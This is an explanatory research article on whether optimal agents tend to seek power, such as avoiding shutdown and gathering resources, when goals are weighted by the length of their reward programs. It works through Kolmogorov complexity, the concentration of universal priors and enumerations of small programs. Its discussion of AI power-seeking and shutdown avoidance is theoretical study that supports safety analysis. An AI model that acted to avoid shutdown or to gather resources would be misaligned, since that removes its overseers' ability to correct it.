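# Power-seeking when a few shortest reward programs carry most of the probability

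## What does it mean to weight goals by the length of their programs?

In AI safety research, power-seeking is behaviour that keeps many future options open, such as gathering resources or avoiding shutdown. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2012 that agents with very different final goals would have reasons to behave this way, since survival and resources help with almost any goal. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalised part of this idea in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proving that in many environments most goals make power-seeking actions optimal. "Most" here is a count in which a goal and each of its relabelled versions count once. But few people expect AI systems' goals to be spread evenly over everything mathematically possible, and one alternative is to give more probability to goals that a short computer program can describe. Stating this alternative precisely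 requires definitions from reinforcement learning and from algorithmic information theory, which measures information by program length.

### Environments, rewards and optimal behaviour

The usual model of an agent acting over time is the Markov decision process. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues, 2026) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state, and a reward. At every step the agent observes the current state, takes an action, collects a reward and moves to the next state. "Markov" means that the reward and the next state depend only on the current state and action. The process is finite if it has finitely many states and actions.

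Turner and colleagues separate the reward function from the environment, which consists of the states, the actions and the rule for moving between states. The reward function assigns one number to each state and is the formal model of a goal.

For example, a robot could be in an environment with five states. It begins in Start, where it can go left or right. Left leads to Off, which it can never leave. Right leads to Hall, and from Hall the robot can enter room A or room B and then stays there for good. Going right is the power-seeking action, because it leaves two final destinations open and going left leaves one. A reward function for this environment is a list of five numbers.

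A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Two common ways to compare policies are by their discounted reward and by their average reward. Discounted reward is the sum of rewards over time, with a reward that arrives t steps from now multiplied by γ^t, where γ is between 0 and 1, so that later rewards count for less. Average reward is the long-run mean per step. The two measures can favor different policies. Suppose the robot gets a reward of 0.95 per step in Off, 1 per step in room A, and nothing in the other states. With γ = 0.9, going left is worth 0.95 × (0.9 + 0.81 + ...) = 8.55, while going right and on to A is worth 0.81 + 0.729 + ... = 8.1, because the robot spends an extra step in Hall. Going left is therefore better at γ = 0.9, but going right is better once γ exceeds 0.95, and also under average reward.

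A policy is optimal if no other policy does better from any state. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), Belomestny and colleagues note that there is always an optimal policy that depends only on the current state, and that in finite discounted problems this policy can also be deterministic. A reward function may have several optimal policies. If every state gives the same reward, all policies are optimal, so going left is as good as going right.

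### From programs to probabilities

The reference machine is a fixed universal computer, one that can run any program. A reward program is a string of zeros and ones that makes this machine print a reward function and halt. A program of length n gets the weight 2^-n, the chance that n tosses of a fair coin would produce it, so each extra bit halves the weight.

If every string were a program, the 2^n strings of length n would contribute a total weight of 1 for each n, and the sum over all lengths would be infinite. The standard remedy is to use a prefix-free set of programs, in which no program is the beginning of another. If the coin is tossed forever, at most one program from such a set can stand at the start of the resulting sequence, because if two did, the shorter would be the beginning of the longer. The probabilities that the sequence starts with each program therefore add up to at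 most 1, which is Kraft's inequality. The set 0, 10, 110, 111 reaches this limit exactly: 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1. For a universal machine the total is less than 1, and Tadaki (2008), in *A statistical mechanical interpretation of algorithmic information theory*, interprets it as the probability that the machine halts when coin tosses fill its program tape.

Being prefix-free makes programs longer, since each one must encode where it ends. Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016), in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*, give a crude method that puts as many ones as the string has bits, then a zero, before the string itself, so 01 becomes 11001. Cleverer codes add far fewer bits. Tadaki gives an upper bound of n + 2 log₂ n bits, plus a constant, for any string of n bits, so a thousand-bit list needs at most about twenty extra bits plus the constant.

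The description length of a reward function R, written K(R), is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. The name in the literature is Kolmogorov complexity. The universal prior over reward functions adds up all the programs for R, long ones included:

P(R) = (1/Z) × the sum of 2^-|p| over all programs p that output R.

Here |p| is the length of p, and Z is the same sum over every program that outputs a valid reward function, meaning one number for each state. Dividing by Z discards the programs that run forever or print something else, and makes the probabilities add up to 1. Reward functions whose values no program can print get probability zero, but every list of fractions gets positive probability because some program can print it. If each state's reward were instead drawn independently from a continuous range, any single reward function, even a constant one, would have probability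 zero.

No algorithm computes K in general. To be sure that a program is the shortest, we would have to know that no shorter one eventually prints the same output, but no general method can tell which programs halt. Finding a program that prints the output usually gives only an upper bound on K. Worked examples therefore use small hand-made languages, which are not universal but allow exact sums.

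If the robot's rewards are limited to 0 and 1, the programs could take three forms. The program 0 gives every state a reward of 0. The prefix 10 followed by a three-bit state number gives that state a reward of 1 and every other state 0. Three of the eight possible numbers match no state, so those programs produce no valid output. The prefix 11 followed by five bits sets each state's reward separately, with one bit per state.

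| Reward function | How many | K | Weight of each | Probability of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero everywhere | 1 | 1 bit | 1/2 + 1/128 | 56% |
| 1 in a single state | 5 | 5 bits | 1/32 + 1/128 | 4.3% |
| All others | 26 | 7 bits | 1/128 | 0.9% |

Under equal weighting, each of the 32 reward functions would have about 3% of the probability. The function "1 everywhere" is in the bottom row because this language has no short program for it, even though it rewards exactly the same behaviour as "zero everywhere".

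### What the constants hide

In the table the shortest program accounts for nearly all of a reward function's weight wherever there is more than one. It is not obvious that this should hold on a universal machine, where every reward function has infinitely many programs (one can always pad a program with useless instructions) and the long ones might together outweigh the shortest. The coding theorem limits how far that can go:

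P(R) = 2^(-K(R) + O(1)),

where O(1) stands for a quantity that stays within fixed bounds however R varies. Tadaki (2008), in *The Tsallis entropy and the Shannon entropy of a universal probability*, gives the equivalent form in which K is minus the logarithm of the probability, up to a constant. The proof idea is fairly simple. Run all programs side by side and keep a running total of the weight behind each output. Whenever the total for R passes a new power of one half, reserve a codeword of about the matching length for R. Kraft's inequality guarantees room for all these codewords, and one fixed decoder can rebuild the list, so a large total weight forces a short program to exist. Summing over all programs and keeping only the shortest are thus interchangeable up to a constant factor, as *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2011) also notes.

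That constant depends on the reference machine, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that it is small. In the toy language, the gap between K and minus log₂ P is under half a bit. On a universal machine it could be ten bits, which would leave each probability uncertain by a factor of about a thousand. That uncertainty hardly matters when comparing a goal of a hundred bits with one of a million, but it prevents us from ranking a 20-bit goal against a 25-bit one. Such close comparisons matter when a prior puts much of its probability on a few very short programs.

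Renormalising adds the term log₂(1/Z), which is the same for every reward function in a given environment. According to a new derivation from the coding theorem, this term is roughly the description length of the number of states, so it grows about logarithmically with that number.

The invariance theorem limits how much description lengths can change when the reference machine changes. If U is universal, it can run any program written for another machine V through an interpreter, a fixed piece of code that translates V's programs. So the description length of any R on U is at most its description length on V plus the length of the interpreter, and the same holds with the machines exchanged. This constant is small for reasonable machines, according to *Universal Intelligence* (2007), and *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* contains a similar remark. But "small" refers to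 length, and a shift of 10 bits in K changes a weight by a factor of 2^10, or 1,024.

For any reward function, the theorem allows a universal machine that gives that function almost all the probability. The machine outputs the chosen function as soon as it reads a zero among its first ten bits. If all ten are ones, it runs the rest of the tape as an ordinary program on U. Every other reward function takes at most ten more bits to describe than it did on U, yet the chosen one has over 99.9% of the probability. The post *the probability of an event under a simplicity prior* uses a similar construction for the case in which an AI system ends up with a catastrophic value function, and concludes that a simplicity prior alone sets no meaningful bound on the probability of that outcome. It seems right that nobody would choose such a machine, but anyone who rejects it for that reason concedes that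 the choice of machine carries real assumptions about which goals are likely.

*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) discusses the use of universal priors to forecast data. It reports that defenders of these priors answer this problem by arguing that priors built on different machines converge as data accumulate. For an AI system's goal, this helps only to the extent that there are data about the goal. Before anyone has observed the system or its training, there are no data to reduce the differences between the priors.

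### With or without the environment

So far, a reward program has had to produce its list of numbers without any input. We can also give the program a description of the environment as input, without counting that description toward the program's length. The length of the shortest such program is K(R given the environment), which can be far smaller than K(R).

A short program can compute a reward function that assigns each state the number of other states reachable from it, provided the program receives the environment as input and can follow its transitions. Without that input, the program may have to contain the whole map. Similarly, a short program can assign a reward of 1 to the state with no way out by searching the map for that state. Without the map, the program has to name the state, which takes about twenty bits in an environment of a million arbitrarily numbered states. In general,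 K(R given the environment) is at most K(R) plus a constant, because a program can ignore its input. K(R) is at most K(R given the environment) plus the length of a program for the environment, plus a constant.

Everitt and colleagues use an intermediate option in their work on functions between finite sets. Their programs receive the set of inputs and the set of possible values, which for a reward function would mean the list of states without the rule for moving between them. The right choice depends on where we suppose the goal comes from. If a designer writes the reward with the environment's structure in view, goals that mention dead ends or reachable states have short programs. If the goal forms without reference to that structure, K(R) is the better measure.

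### Why weight goals this way?

Everitt and colleagues argue that if some unknown computer program generated a function, it is more natural to spread belief evenly over programs than over functions. An even spread over functions puts nearly all its weight on functions that look random and that no program much shorter than a full list of their values can describe. With a thousand states and rewards of 0 or 1, nearly all the weight falls on goals that have no pattern and take about a thousand bits to write down.

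The No Free Lunch theorems establish that all search methods perform equally well on average when a function and every rearrangement of its values are equally likely. The counting behind the power-seeking theorems also treats rearranged reward functions alike. Everitt and colleagues prove that some search methods do better than others under the universal prior, although the advantage is limited. So dropping the equal treatment of rearrangements can change a conclusion in principle, but how much it changes has to be determined separately.

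Turner and colleagues concede in a footnote that some versions of a goal may be more likely than others in practice, and they add in their discussion that designers usually try to specify a good reward function.

The proposal to reweight goals by simplicity came from a reader writing as Ofer, in an online discussion with Turner. Ofer considered an environment whose states include a complete log of the agent's past actions. No two sequences of actions then lead to the same state, so the map of states is a regular tree and every action leaves equally many futures open. If each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, no action is favoured over any other. Ofer found it implausible that a log with no influence on anything else could remove the case for power-seeking, and suggested weighting each reward function to reflect the chance of meeting an AI system with that goal.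 Ofer thought this weighting should probably involve a simplicity prior. Whether trained systems follow such a prior is an empirical question, and the universal prior is at best a first guess at the answer.

Turner agreed that the goals people would want to give an agent are highly structured, and that a simplicity prior might capture this to a first approximation. But Turner held that most goals in the logged environment do not favour power-seeking, and doubted that the new weighting would have the effect Ofer wanted, because many simple reward functions depend on the log. "Give reward 1 if the first ten actions were all left" is short, and it makes going left optimal whatever the agent gives up by doing so. Ofer answered that such simple reward functions are very few compared with all those that depend on the log. That is true, but it again counts reward functions instead of weighting them,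 and under a universal prior a few short programs can outweigh all the others.

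## How much of the probability do the shortest programs hold?

Under the universal prior, each extra bit halves the weight of a program and, by the coding theorem, roughly halves the weight of a reward function. But the number of programs can grow with length almost as fast as the weight of each one shrinks, so the halving alone doesn't show that a few goals hold nearly all the probability.

Some finite set of goals certainly holds at least 99% of the probability, but this is a weaker claim than saying that a few of the shortest programs hold most of it. If we add up the goals' probabilities in any order, the running total approaches 1, so it passes 99% after finitely many steps. The same argument works for every probability distribution over a list of separate items, including a fair lottery among 10^100 goals, where 99% of the goals are needed to hold 99% of the probability. The useful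 quantity is the concentration of the prior, meaning how few reward functions hold a given share of the probability.

### Two toy priors

Two invented priors follow the halving rule exactly and still differ enormously in concentration. In both, every program prints a different goal.

Toy prior A has one program of each length (0, 10, 110, 1110 and so on), with weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. The top five goals hold 31/32 of the probability, or 96.9%, and the top seven hold more than 99%.

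Toy prior B has more programs at greater lengths. Its programs of length n have a total weight of 1/(n(n+1)). Since this equals 1/n − 1/(n+1), programs of length 1 to N hold exactly 1 − 1/(N+1) of the probability. Programs of up to 9 bits therefore hold 90% of it, but reaching 99% requires including programs of up to 99 bits. Each program of length n still has weight 2^-n, so there are 2^n/(n(n+1)) of them, or about 6 × 10^25 at length 99.

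These counts are not whole numbers at small lengths (length 2 would have two thirds of a program). Rounding down and carrying the leftover weight to the next length fixes this and barely changes the totals. After rounding, one program holds half the probability, the top five hold 81%, and the top 20 hold just under 90%. The next 9% is spread over about 10^26 more programs.

### The weight at each length

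Whether a universal prior resembles A or B depends on W(n), the total weight of all its programs of length n. Kraft's inequality guarantees only that these totals add up to at most 1. A sharper bound comes from a small change to the reference machine. Let the altered machine run each program as usual but, once the program halts, print the program's length in place of its output. If coin tosses supply the program, the altered machine prints n with probability W(n). By the coding theorem, a number that appears with probability W(n) has a description of about log₂(1/W(n)) bits or fewer, so

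W(n) ≤ C × 2^-K(n),

where K(n) is the description length of the number n, and C is a constant that depends on the machine.

W is a lower-semicomputable semimeasure. It is a semimeasure because its values are never negative and add up to at most 1. It is lower-semicomputable because an algorithm can approach each value from below, by running all programs side by side and adding 2^-n whenever a program of length n halts. Universal weights are at least as large, up to a constant factor, as those of any other lower-semicomputable semimeasure, and the bound is one instance of this. Tadaki (2010), in *Properties of Optimal Prefix-Free Machines as Instantaneous Codes*, uses the same kind of argument to bound the number of programs for a single output. Tadaki credits Robert Solovay with the result for all outputs together, which is that the number of programs of at most n bits is 2^(n − K(n)), within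 a constant factor.

There are so many because the shortest program for the number n can be padded with arbitrary bits to a total length of n. A machine that decodes n first can stop reading at the right place and then print the arbitrary bits. There are 2^(n − K(n)) such programs, with a total weight of 2^-K(n). A standard reference machine can run them too if each is preceded by an interpreter, which makes them slightly longer. On standard machines, W(n) is therefore within a constant factor of 2^-K(n).

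Other universal machines can have gaps, meaning lengths at which they have no programs. Calude, Nies and colleagues (2011), in *Universal recursively enumerable sets of strings*, describe one whose programs all have even length, so odd lengths have no weight. They prove matching upper and lower bounds for windows of neighbouring lengths instead of single lengths. Gaps also occur in practice, as in the machine from *Computing A Glimpse of Randomness*, whose program lengths are all divisible by seven.

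Some of the long programs are padded copies of short ones, but most are not. Calude and colleagues cite a proof that the number of different outputs whose shortest program has about n bits is also at least a constant fraction of 2^(n − K(n)).

K(n) is small compared with n. According to *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction*, it is at most log₂ n + 2 log₂ log₂ n plus a constant, or about 29 bits plus the constant when n is one million. So the programs of exactly a million bits hold at least 2^-29 of the weight, up to a constant factor. Some lengths hold much more than this bound guarantees. For example, 10^100 takes 333 bits to write in binary, but "ten to the power of a hundred" is a far shorter description, so programs 10^100 bits long hold correspondingly more weight.

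### How slowly the tail shrinks

Summing the bound over all lengths beyond N shows that programs longer than N hold a total probability of at least a constant divided by log N. If this tail shrank at exactly that rate, halving it would require squaring N. In toy prior B the tail is 1/(N+1), so roughly doubling N halves it. The tail of a universal prior is therefore eventually much heavier than that of B.

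The tail of the universal weights shrinks more slowly than any computable rate. For any computable sequence that falls steadily to zero, the drops between successive terms form a convergent series. Each universal weight exceeds the corresponding drop, up to a constant factor, so the tails of the weights exceed the tails of the series up to the same factor. Bauwens (2013) notes this for computable series in general in *Prefix and plain Kolmogorov complexity characterizations of 2-randomness*.

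In *Busy beavers and Kolmogorov complexity*, Andreev (2017) studies the matching cut-off, the point beyond which less than 2^-n of the universal weight remains. This cut-off grows faster than any computable function of n. Andreev proves that it is close to the largest number that any program of at most n bits can print, up to a change in n of slightly more than log₂ n. That number is a version of the busy beaver function, which Tibor Radó introduced in 1962 as the longest output of a halting machine with a given number of internal states.

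These results describe how the remainder shrinks as the cut-off grows, but the constants in them can be tiny, so they don't determine where any particular machine reaches 99%. If we mix toy prior A with one part in a million of a universal prior, the mixture is still universal, because it gives every goal at least a millionth of its probability under the universal prior. Yet the mixture's top seven goals hold more than 99% of the probability, and the slow tail affects only the last millionth.

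### Entropy and the effective number of goals

Entropy, the average of log₂(1/p), measures how spread out a distribution is. It is roughly the average number of bits the best code needs to record which goal was drawn. Tadaki proves that every universal probability over all finite strings has infinite entropy.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the entropy is finite. Since log₂(1/p) equals K up to a constant, the sum of K(s) × 2^-K(s) over all outputs s would be a finite number d. Dividing each term by d would give weights that add up to 1. An algorithm could approach these weights from below (after setting aside finitely many outputs with small K), so each weight would be at most some constant c times the universal weight 2^-K(s). Then K(s) × 2^-K(s)/d ≤ c × 2^-K(s), so K(s) ≤ cd for every output. This is impossible because only finitely many outputs have descriptions below any fixed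 length.

A related theorem by Tadaki implies that the average program length is infinite too. The average stays infinite if we replace the length with its logarithm, or with any other computable function of it that grows without limit. The average length is also infinite in toy prior B, where it equals the divergent sum 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + .... In toy prior A, it is two bits.

Tadaki also considers power sums, in which each probability p is raised to a power q before adding. Raising q shifts weight from the many improbable outputs to the few probable ones. For a universal probability, the sum converges if q is at least 1, because p^q is then no larger than p. It diverges if q is between 0 and 1. To see this, consider the 2^n strings of n bits. Each has a description of at most n + 2 log₂ n bits plus a constant, so together they contribute at least a constant times 2^((1−q)n)/n^(2q), which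 grows without limit as n increases.

The case q = 2 has a simple interpretation. The sum of p² is the probability that two independent draws from the prior give the same goal. Its reciprocal,

effective number of goals = 1 / (sum of p²),

equals k if k goals are equally likely, and it is finite even when the entropy is infinite. The following table applies these measures to the toy priors and to the small reward language for the robot with five states.

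| | Toy prior A | Toy prior B | Robot language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the likeliest goal | 50% | 50% | 56% |
| Goals needed for 99% | 7 | about 10^26 | 31 of 32 |
| Effective number of goals | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.1 |
| Entropy | 2 bits | infinite | 3.0 bits |

Squaring makes small probabilities negligible, so all three have an effective number of about three, even though the number of goals needed to reach 99% of the probability ranges from seven to 10^26. If a single goal holds half the probability, the effective number is at most four, however the other half is distributed. Tadaki constructs universal probabilities in which one string holds more than half of the weight, and the same construction can bring that string's share as close to 100% as desired. The entropy of these distributions is still infinite. A low effective number is therefore good evidence that a few goals dominate the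 draws, but it does not justify ignoring the remaining goals, which might all favour the same action.

### Why one half per bit is a borderline case

A steeper penalty on length would concentrate the probability much more on the shortest programs. In *Algorithmic Thermodynamics*, Baez and Stay (2013) treat programs like the states of a gas and look for the highest-entropy distribution with a given average program length. In that distribution, each extra bit multiplies a program's weight by the same factor, and the average length is finite if that factor is below one half.

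At exactly one half, the average length becomes infinite. Tadaki showed that above one half the weights add up to infinity, so they cannot be turned into probabilities. The universal prior is therefore the flattest prior of this form.

If toy prior B kept its programs but divided the weight by four for each extra bit, 99% of the probability would lie within 4 bits after renormalising, instead of within 99 bits. Anyone who wants a handful of goals to hold nearly all the probability could adopt this penalty. But they would need to justify it separately, because filling a program tape with coin tosses halves the weight for each extra bit.

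### Within a single environment

The entropy is infinite only because infinitely many outputs are possible. A fixed environment with S states and L reward levels has only L^S reward functions, so the entropy is at most S log₂ L bits. With a thousand states and rewards of 0 or 1, the maximum is 1,000 bits.

Long programs can still hold much of the weight. Some programs first describe S and then list the S rewards one by one, again limited to 0 and 1. Each of the 2^S reward functions has one such program, of length K(S) + S plus a constant. Together these programs weigh 2^-K(S), up to a constant factor. The normalising constant Z is also about 2^-K(S), so their share of the prior doesn't shrink as the environment grows. This new derivation shows that some fixed fraction of the prior is always spread evenly over all the reward functions, nearly all of which have no pattern.

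In the robot language this fraction is 28%, because the literal lists hold 1/4 of the weight before renormalising. On a universal machine it might be far smaller. If the constants add up to ten bits, the guaranteed fraction is about 0.1%. The entropy for an environment of a million states would still be at least about 1,000 bits, because the even part alone contributes 0.1% of a million bits.

### How the reference machine sets the top

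We can prove the slow tail for every universal machine, but the top few goals' share of the probability depends on which machine we pick. We saw a universal machine earlier that gives one chosen reward function over 99.9% of the probability, and there are others that give the top few goals almost none.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, study an idealised agent that plans using a universal prior over environments. They build a universal machine that first reads m bits and uses them to scramble the agent's first m actions. Since every scrambling is equally likely, no action has an advantage during those steps. The machine has no programs of m bits or fewer.

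The same construction works for reward functions. In an environment with k states and rewards of 0 or 1, suppose a machine reads k random bits, then runs the rest of the tape as a program on a universal machine U. If the program prints a list of k rewards, the new machine flips the reward of each state whose bit is 1. It leaves all other outputs unchanged. The random bits turn any list into each of the 2^k possible lists with equal probability, so all reward functions for this environment are equally likely. The new machine is still universal, because starting the tape with k zeros gives the same output as U, and this makes no description more than k bits longer. So however large k is, there is at least one universal machine for which a handful of reward functions does not hold nearly all the probability.

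There are many possibilities between these extremes. Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen (2025), in *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?*, prove that we can choose any whole-number program lengths and find a universal machine with exactly those lengths, provided that they satisfy Kraft's inequality, an algorithm can approach them from above, and they stay within a constant of the ordinary description lengths. For example, we could give each of a thousand reward functions a shortest program of ten bits. Together they would hold at least 97.6% of the probability, and no single one could have more than 2.5%. Every other description would be only about six bits longer.

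Leike and Hutter call their machine unnatural because it has no short programs and its design depends on m. But nobody has the standard of naturalness, precise to within a few bits, that is needed to rule out every contrived machine.

Bauwens and colleagues describe attempts to find such a standard. Kolmogorov expected description lengths on reasonable machines to differ by hundreds of bits. Leonid Levin, another founder of the theory, hoped for tens of bits, and pointed out that description length often appears in an exponent, where larger differences make a result useless in practice. Levin and Gregory Chaitin each proposed a specific machine, but neither was used much afterwards.

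For ordinary programming languages, the constants can be far larger. Bauwens and colleagues recall that an interpreter for a language like Pascal could fit into several kilobytes on 8-bit computers, which suggests, as a rough analogy, constants of 10,000 to 100,000 bits. Minimal languages have smaller constants. In John Tromp's version of combinatory logic, which has almost no built-in operations, the universal program takes 425 bits, but a basic inequality about the description length of a pair still has a constant of 1,876 bits.

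With constants this large, the theorems cannot determine how much of the probability the top few goals hold. Toy prior B is probably the better guide to what is possible: a few programs can hold a majority while the rest of the probability spreads over astronomically many others. The only way to find out how large that majority is in a given language, and which goals make it up, is to run the language's short programs.

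## What have enumerations of short programs shown?

Several groups have run every short program in a small language and counted how often each output appeared. The outputs were strings, or functions from strings to strings, so the results apply to reward functions only by analogy. But the counts do show how concentrated the probability was in these languages, which the theorems do not determine.

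### All the Turing machines with five states

A Turing machine moves along a tape one cell at a time, reading and writing symbols. Soler-Toscano, Zenil and colleagues (2012), in *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines*, studied every machine with five states and two symbols. Each machine follows a table of ten entries, one for each combination of state and symbol, and there are 22 ways to fill each entry. That makes 22^10 machines, or about 26.6 trillion. The researchers used symmetry to cut the list to 9.7 trillion, and they did not need to run the 42% of those that had no instruction to halt. Running the rest took 18 days on 25 processors.

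Each machine started on a blank tape, and its output was the stretch of tape it had visited when it halted. The researchers stopped every run after 500 steps. Machines that halt later than that are very rare. In a sample of 12.3 billion machines, only 50 halted between step 500 and step 5,000, though at least one five-state machine halts only after 47,176,870 steps.

About 26% of all the machines halted, according to a new calculation from the published frequencies. Two of the 22 possible first entries make the machine write one symbol and stop, so 1/11 of all machines halt immediately. Every other machine visits at least two cells, so only the machines that halt immediately output a single symbol. They produce 35% of the outputs, so the fraction of all machines that halted is 1/11 divided by 0.35.

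| Length of output | Different strings | Share of outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 symbol | 2 | 35.0% |
| 2 symbols | 4 | 39.8% |
| 3 symbols | 8 | 18.3% |
| 4 or more | 99,594 | 6.8% |

Just 14 of the 99,608 strings account for 93% of the outputs, and the effective number of strings is about 9.5. The outputs are this concentrated even though every machine counts equally. A machine that halts immediately uses one entry of its table, and the other nine can contain anything, so 22^9 machines behave identically. A run that uses k entries occurs in a fraction 22^-k of all tables. Each additional entry therefore makes a run 22 times less likely, much as an extra 4.5 bits of program length would.

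However, most of this concentration comes from the lengths of the strings. *A Review of Methods for Estimating Algorithmic Complexity* notes that small machines tend to sort strings by length. In a fixed environment, every reward function is a list of the same length, so the relevant comparison is between strings of equal length. All four two-symbol strings are equally common. Of the three-symbol outputs, 000 and 111 each make up 13.0%, and the least common strings, 010 and 101, each make up 12.0%, compared with 12.5% in an even split. For an environment with three states and rewards of 0 or 1, this prior would hardly differ from counting every reward function equally.

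The preference for simple patterns is easier to see in longer strings. The 128 binary strings of length seven fall into 31 frequency groups. The two constant strings are the most frequent, followed by those that are constant except for the first or last symbol, and then the two alternating strings. Irregular strings such as 1110100 are the least frequent.

Soler-Toscano and colleagues also compared these results with those for four-state machines. The rankings of the 1,832 strings that both sets produced agree closely, with a rank correlation of 0.93. But the estimated description lengths differ by up to five bits, a factor of 32 in probability. The share of the two one-symbol strings also falls, from 41% with four states to 35% with five. The order of the strings seems fairly robust, but their probabilities, which determine concentration, are less robust.

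### Programs that compute functions

A reward function assigns a number to each state, so an enumeration of functions is a closer comparison. Ozelim and Zenil (2026), in *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference*, ran all 86 million valid programs of up to 13 instructions in a minimal language. The language has five instructions: move left, move right, flip the current bit, and open or close a loop. Each program starts with its input on the tape. A program of L instructions takes about 2.58 × (L + 1) bits, including an end marker, and each additional bit halves its weight.

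A count of the valid programs at each length shows that the three programs with a single instruction hold 32% of the weight, and the 13 programs with one or two instructions hold 59%. The 67 million programs with 13 instructions make up 78% of all the programs but hold only 0.3% of the weight. On the three shortest inputs, the functions that the single-instruction programs compute hold at least 40% of the weight rather than 32%, because some longer programs compute them too (flipping a bit three times is the same as flipping it once).

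Ozelim and Zenil also work through an example with the 155 strings of up to three instructions and list 106 of them as programs that never halt. Exactly 106 of the strings have mismatched brackets, which makes them invalid programs, so the example isn't evidence that programs that run forever dominate the prior.

The total weight of programs falls quickly with length because each extra instruction multiplies the number of valid programs by less than five but divides the weight of each by about six. The tail of a universal prior cannot shrink this fast. The invariance theorem requires a language that can run any other machine's programs by adding a fixed number of bits. This language can compute anything computable, but it cannot do that with this code. Languages that are easy to enumerate may therefore make a universal prior look more concentrated than it is.

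The choice of language also affects which functions are likely. The tape is filled with zeros, so programs print zeros more easily, and when they get no input, their first output bit is 1 only 28% of the time. Ozelim and Zenil removed this bias by adding to each program a bit that swaps the roles of 0 and 1. In a prior over goals, a similar bias towards zeros would make states more likely to have no reward.

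### Simplicity bias in other systems

The same pattern occurs in systems that are not general-purpose computers. Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, fed random inputs into several scientific models. If P(x) is the probability of an output x and C(x) is its estimated complexity, based on how well a compression method shortens it, they find that approximately

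P(x) ≤ 2^(−a·C(x) − b),

where a and b depend on the system but not on the output.

The bound holds because, given the rules of a system, we can list all its outputs with their probabilities. A standard code then describes an output of probability p in about log₂(1/p) bits. A likely output therefore has a short description given the rules, and if the rules are also simple, so is the output. This would apply to any simple process that generates goals, even one that doesn't write programs by tossing coins.

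In a model of how 55-letter RNA molecules fold, half of all inputs led to fewer than 0.1% of the possible outputs. The figure was 0.6% for a financial trading model, 2% for a model of the daily biological clock and 3% for a set of rules that draw plants. Such small percentages can still be many outputs, since 0.1% of a billion is a million.

Dingle and colleagues also tested a map defined by a matrix of random numbers. More than half of the inputs again mapped to fewer than 0.1% of the outputs, but these common outputs were not especially simple. The matrix itself has a long description, so the outputs it produces most often can be complicated. The concentration of probability on a few goals alone is therefore not evidence that those goals are simple.

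Later work has extended the list of systems. *Bounding phenotype transition probabilities via conditional complexity* includes protein shapes, finite-state machines and deep neural networks. *How symmetry and complexity shape three-dimensional programmable self-assembly* (2026) adds a model of tooth development. It also repeats an earlier point from Dingle and colleagues that a simple output can still be rare. The bound is only an upper limit on probability. Complex outputs can also hold most of the total probability because there are so many more of them.

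### The Legg-Hutter intelligence measure

The closest precedent for averaging over goals in this way is a proposed definition of machine intelligence. In *Universal Intelligence*, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter score an agent by its performance across all computable environments, giving more weight to simpler ones:

score of agent π = the sum over environments μ of 2^-K(μ) × V(π, μ),

where V(π, μ) is the total reward that π can expect in μ. In this literature, an environment includes its rewards. To turn the formula into a statement about power-seeking, we would sum over reward functions in a fixed environment and replace V with 1 if a given action is optimal and 0 if it is not.

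*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that environments with description lengths of at most 100 bits almost completely determine the score, even though almost all environments have longer descriptions. In toy prior B, programs of up to 100 bits hold 99% of the probability. But the objection depends on which universal machine is used, because a universal machine may have no programs that short.

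Hibbard, in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, proves that the measure needs some constraint on the machine. His proof resembles the earlier construction of a universal machine that gives one chosen reward function over 99.9% of the probability. For any environment μ, he builds a machine on which the program 1 computes μ and ordinary programs run only after n + 1 zeros. The weight of μ is then 1/2, and all other environments together weigh at most 2^-n. An agent's score is therefore half its performance in μ, plus an amount that approaches zero as n increases.

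Hibbard adds that on every machine, a finite number of environments determine all but a tiny part of the score. A few lucky early actions in the simplest environments can give a weak agent a lead that a better agent never makes up in the difficult ones. As a remedy, Hibbard proposes defining the machine by an ordinary programming language with numerical operations, so that likely environments look more like the physical world.

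Leike and Hutter show how far a bad choice of machine can distort the results. Their main example is AIXI, the ideal agent for a given universal prior, which gets the highest possible score if the measure uses the same prior. If AIXI's first action is a, we can define an environment that gives a reward of 0 forever after a and 1 forever after any other first action. A mixture of 99.9% this environment and 0.1% the original prior is still universal, but under the new measure this AIXI scores at most 0.001, while any agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999. Leike and Hutter also prove that for every computable policy, including one that does nothing, and for any chosen margin, some universal prior puts the policy's score within that margin of the maximum.

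Requiring the new machine to run the old one's programs with few extra bits doesn't prevent this, since a mixture like the one above needs only about ten. Leike and Hutter describe Markus Müller's attempt to find a natural machine by weighting machines according to how easily they simulate each other. It failed because the weights never settle into a stable distribution. According to *Solomonoff induction* (2026), many still regard the choice of machine as a main challenge for the theory.

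Researchers also disagree about whether short programs deserve more weight. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Legg and Hutter's appeal to Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Hibbard argues that the principle suits programs used as answers, which explain what an agent has observed. In an intelligence test the programs are questions, and harder questions should arguably count for more. A prior over goals seems to fall between these two cases, since its programs are guesses about an AI system's goals but have no observations to explain yet.

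### Sampling environments and discarding the trivial ones

*An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) turned the definition into a practical test. The test uses BF, a language with eight symbols, with an added instruction that writes a random symbol. Each sampled program acts as an environment by reading the agent's actions and writing rewards and observations.

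Many short programs are useless as tests. Legg and Veness deleted code that does nothing, such as a step right followed by a step left. They also discarded programs that lacked a read instruction or a write instruction, and those that ran for more than 1,000 steps in one interaction cycle. About 90% of programs stayed within that limit.

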